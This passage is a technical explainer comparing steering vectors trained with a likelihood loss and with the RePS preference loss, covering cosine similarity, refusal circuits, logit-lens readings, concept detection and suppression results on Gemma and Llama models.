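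The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, whatever their lengths. The residual stream of Llama-3.2-3B has 3,072 numbers per token, and two random vectors of that size typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero.

### Similar vectors for AxBench concepts

Wu, Yu and colleagues compared the vectors that the likelihood loss and RePS produced for the same AxBench concept, and described their cosine similarities as high. So the two losses seem to find much the same direction for each of these concepts.

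Two vectors can have a high cosine similarity and still differ in a useful way. In the earlier invented example, the concept contributed 713 units of training signal and gpt-4o-mini's writing habits contributed 360. Suppose the concept and the habits are perpendicular, a likelihood-trained vector points along their sum, and a preference-trained vector points along the concept alone. Their cosine similarity is then 713/√(713² + 360²), or 0.89, even though the preference-trained vector contains none of the unwanted style.

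Shared style can also raise the cosine between vectors that have nothing else in common. In the same example, likelihood-trained vectors for two unrelated concepts, such as gambling and biochemical compounds, would have a cosine of 0.20. The cosines between vectors for different concepts would therefore be a useful baseline. Another would be the cosine between two likelihood-trained vectors for the same concept, each trained on half of the examples. If that cosine were no higher than the cosine between a likelihood-trained vector and a RePS vector, there would be little reason to think that the losses produce different directions.

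High cosines would also be unsurprising if RePS is close to a likelihood loss, as it is when its weight β⁺ uses summed log-probabilities.

### Different vectors for refusal

Cheng and colleagues found a very different result for a single concept, refusal. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, the cosines between a likelihood-trained vector, a preference-trained vector and a difference-of-means vector ranged from 0.10 to 0.42. This range covers all the pairs, so the cosine between the likelihood and preference vectors could be anywhere in it. A cosine of 0.10 is well above chance, but even at 0.42, only 18% of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

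All the vectors nevertheless worked about equally well, making the models refuse 97% to 100% of harmless requests. Scores this close to the maximum could hide differences in quality, and some appeared when Cheng and colleagues set a random selection of each vector's numbers to zero. Neither loss consistently produced the more robust vector. In Gemma, the preference vector still caused refusals on 98.5% of harmless requests with 81% of its numbers zeroed, while the likelihood vector caused refusals on only 10% with 75% zeroed. In Llama, the likelihood vector caused refusals on 88% with 78% zeroed, compared with 44% for the preference vector with 76% zeroed.

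Cheng and colleagues then traced how each vector affects the output. They treated the model as a network of attention heads and feed-forward blocks, with an edge wherever one part's output feeds into another. An edge is important if the change it carries moves the next-token prediction from the unsteered model's choice to the steered model's. The most important edges form a circuit. In both models, about a tenth of the edges after the steering layer were enough to recover 85% of the difference-of-means vector's effect.

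For any two of the three vectors, the larger circuit contained about 90% of the smaller one's edges. Random circuits of the same sizes would overlap by at most 15%. The circuits were also interchangeable. When Cheng and colleagues applied one vector but reset every edge outside another vector's circuit to its unsteered value, most of the effect remained. Less than 10% of the effect remained when they used random circuits twice as large.

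### Why different vectors can share a circuit

Much of a vector can have no effect on later layers. Suppose the stream has three numbers and only the first affects refusal. The vectors (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2) then have the same effect on refusal, but their cosine is only 0.2. A stream with thousands of numbers leaves far more room for such differences.

Cheng and colleagues found some evidence that refusal works this way. They estimated how sensitive the output was to each number in the stream and set a vector's numbers to zero wherever the sensitivity was low. The vectors kept most of their effect with about 85% of their numbers removed in Gemma and 96% in Llama. The remaining numbers also matched between vectors much more often than they would by chance.

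That match is weaker evidence that the vectors agree than it seems, because the selection depends on how sensitive the later layers are, not on what the vector contains. Two vectors could keep the same positions but have opposite signs at some of them. The match does show that the later layers respond to many of the same positions whichever vector the experimenter applies.

The overlap between circuits is also a coarse measure. An edge connects two parts of the model and can carry many different signals. Some edges near the output may matter for almost any change in what the model writes. Cheng and colleagues studied only refusal, so we don't know how much a refusal circuit would overlap with one for gambling. If that overlap were also 90%, the shared circuit would be little help in judging whether the same thing is learned under both losses.

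### Why the cosines may differ between the studies

The training data may explain part of the disagreement. Wu, Yu and colleagues trained both kinds of vector on steered responses written by gpt-4o-mini, and that model's style could have pushed both in the same direction. Cheng and colleagues trained vectors for each model on its own responses, so the vectors had less of another model's style to pick up.

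The losses differed too, since Cheng and colleagues used only the positive half of RePS. They also trained their preference vectors for far fewer rounds than their likelihood vectors, so the loss is not the only difference between the two sets.

There may be more ways to steer a model towards refusal than towards most AxBench concepts. A vector might cause refusal either by making a request look dangerous or by favouring the opening words of a refusal. Training AxBench vectors with both versions of the preference loss, on the same data and for the same number of updates, would show how much the loss matters.

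### Reading a vector with the logit lens

The logit lens is a way of translating a vector into words. It treats the steering vector as if it were the model's final stream and computes a logit for each token *j* from that token's fixed output vector *u*ⱼ:

$$\text{score}_j = u_j \cdot v$$

Ranking the tokens by score shows which words the vector would make most likely if it acted directly on the output. For a gambling vector, "casino" might be near the top. Wu, Yu and colleagues compared the highest- and lowest-ranked tokens for vectors in Gemma-2-2B and found similar results for the two losses, as expected for vectors with high cosine similarity.

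The logit lens misses whatever the later layers do with the vector. In Cheng and colleagues' Gemma experiment, the top tokens for the likelihood vector included "httphttps" and the Italian word "disambiguazione", which have nothing to do with refusal. They therefore calculated what each later attention head makes of the vector:

$$v_{\text{head}} = (v \odot \gamma)\,W_{\text{head}}$$

Here γ rescales each number in the vector, and *W*_head is the fixed matrix that converts what a head reads into what it writes back to the stream. Applying the logit lens to the result gave much clearer words. For the likelihood vector, one head in layer 16 produced "prohibition" and "forbidding", and it produced similar words for the other two vectors. A head in layer 25 gave words about harm for the preference and difference-of-means vectors, but none of these words were in the likelihood vector's top 100.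 The vectors therefore share some, but not all, of their effects on individual heads.

### Detecting concepts

A steering vector can also serve as a detector. The detector takes the inner product of the vector with the stream at each token in a text, and a high value suggests that the concept is present. The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. If texts with the concept score 9, 7 and 3 and those without it score 5, 2 and 1, the text with the concept scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.89.

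Doubling a vector's length doubles every detection score, so the ranking stays the same. Comparing directions by detection therefore avoids the differences in strength that complicate the steering results.

Wu, Yu and colleagues found that likelihood-trained vectors had a higher average AUROC than RePS vectors on Gemma-2. For scale, Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard* lists averages of 0.695 for sparse autoencoders and 0.652 for principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main direction of variation in data.

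This result is surprising because RePS's removal edit should reward a vector that matches how the model represents the concept while reading, which is also what a detector needs. Either the edit had little influence on the vectors, or something else in RePS outweighed it. For example, if Gemma wrote the neutral responses, a RePS vector would partly separate gpt-4o-mini's style from Gemma's, which would not help detect the concept.

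A method that detects concepts better doesn't necessarily steer better. Wu, Arora and colleagues report in AxBench that simple statistical methods detected concepts best, while prompting was the most reliable way to steer. Difference of means, one of these simple methods, had steering scores of only 0.16 to 0.32 on the four Gemma-2 sets.

### Suppressing concepts

Applying a vector with a negative steering factor should make the model avoid the concept. To test this, Wu, Yu and colleagues had a language model rewrite AlpacaEval instructions to call for the concept. They replaced the concept score with 2 minus the concept score, so for the concept of gambling, an answer full of gambling gets 0 and an answer without any gets 2. The overall score is again the harmonic mean of the concept, instruction and fluency scores. The prompting baseline is a system prompt with an instruction to avoid the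 concept.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector, likelihood | 1.211 | 0.936 | 1.154 | 0.862 | 0.912 | 0.940 |
| Vector, RePS | 1.205 | 0.929 | 1.100 | 0.834 | 1.035 | 1.031 |
| Prompting | 1.397 | 1.396 | 1.447 | 1.431 | 1.297 | 1.258 |

In suppression, the likelihood loss is slightly ahead on all four Gemma-2 sets, and RePS is ahead by about 0.1 on both Gemma-3 models. This is nearly the reverse of the steering results, where RePS had its clearest leads on Gemma-2. On the layer-20 concepts of Gemma-2-9B, RePS has both its largest lead in steering and its largest deficit in suppression.

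In suppression, RePS leads by 0.123 on Gemma-3-12B and trails by 0.054 on Gemma-2-9B. The Gemma-3 averages cover only 100 concepts, and if suppression scores vary between concepts as much as steering scores do, both differences are about 2.3 standard errors. The evidence for a difference would then be about equally strong on both models, though Wu, Yu and colleagues treat the losses as equal on Gemma-2 and RePS as better on Gemma-3.

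The likelihood loss does well here, given that it never trains a vector to work in reverse. Half of the RePS loss covers the absence of the concept, but this brings no improvement on Gemma-2. That half may help more on Gemma-3, although the two model families also differ in their training instructions and answer lengths.

Wu, Yu and colleagues also trained vectors for 20 rules about form, such as using at least four hashtags or answering only in Spanish, and used programs to check whether the model had stopped following them. When users didn't try to override the suppression, the likelihood loss scored higher than RePS in five of six comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.07. With only 20 rules, gaps of this size could easily be chance. When users tried to override it, both kinds of vector generally kept the rules suppressed better than a system prompt did, and RePS scored higher than the likelihood loss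 in five of six comparisons.

On Gemma-3-12B, the vectors were good at suppressing the rules about emojis, exclamation marks and foreign languages, but poor at suppressing those about the past tense, the passive voice and blank lines between paragraphs. Wu, Yu and colleagues suggest that unusual behaviour provides more training signal. A model already puts blank lines between its paragraphs, so the steered responses for that rule contain few unlikely tokens for a likelihood loss to train on, and they differ little from the neutral responses used in a preference loss.

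### Words or whole sequences

Wu, Yu and colleagues suggest that likelihood training finds directions tied to individual words, while RePS finds directions for whole sequences. They base this on the broken text that steered models write at very high steering factors. They think the detection result confirms it, because a vector tied to words should be good at spotting them.

The losses do not obviously explain this difference. Both use the log-probability of a response, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the words before it. RePS also passes the result for the whole response through a logistic function, but this only sets how much the pair counts and does not specifically reward coherent phrases. Subtracting the neutral response is a likelier cause, because it can cancel a general push towards common words such as "is" and "that", which fill the likelihood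 vector's broken text.

The logit lens results don't support the hypothesis either. The logit lens should produce a clearer list of words for a vector tied to individual words, but Wu, Yu and colleagues found similar lists for both losses. In Cheng and colleagues' Gemma experiment, the likelihood vector was the only one of the three for which the logit lens produced no interpretable words.

Their circuits allow one more check. A vector that promotes particular words could act on the output fairly directly, while one that organises sequences might work more through attention, which connects each token to earlier ones. The table shows where the most important edges begin and end, as percentages of the top 100 edges in Gemma and the top 1,000 in Llama. The likelihood vector comes first in each cell and the preference vector second:

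| Edges | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Begin at the steered stream | 18, 23 | 10.1, 14.3 |
| End at the output layer | 31, 38 | 8.3, 8.9 |
| End at feed-forward blocks | 57, 48 | 51.6, 47.3 |
| End at attention values | 12, 13 | 32.5, 33.0 |
| End at attention queries or keys | 0, 1 | 7.6, 10.8 |

The preference vectors have more edges that end at the output layer, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. They also have more edges that end at queries and keys, which determine where the model attends, and this fits the hypothesis. The differences are small, and each column compares only one vector per loss.

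The detection result has other possible explanations. In *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a LessWrong post on the open model OLMo, detectors for harmful text had high AUROCs that barely changed during the model's training. This was probably because a few words were enough to identify the harmful texts, so detectors could work well even on a model with random weights. If AxBench's texts are similar, its detection test mostly measures sensitivity to words. A lower score for RePS vectors would then show that they are less sensitive to those words, but not that they represent sequences instead.

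Shuffling the words in the test texts would be a better experiment and would need no new training. A detector that relies on individual words should do almost as well on shuffled texts, while one that relies on sequences should do much worse. If the hypothesis is right, shuffling should reduce the AUROC of RePS vectors more than that of likelihood-trained ones.
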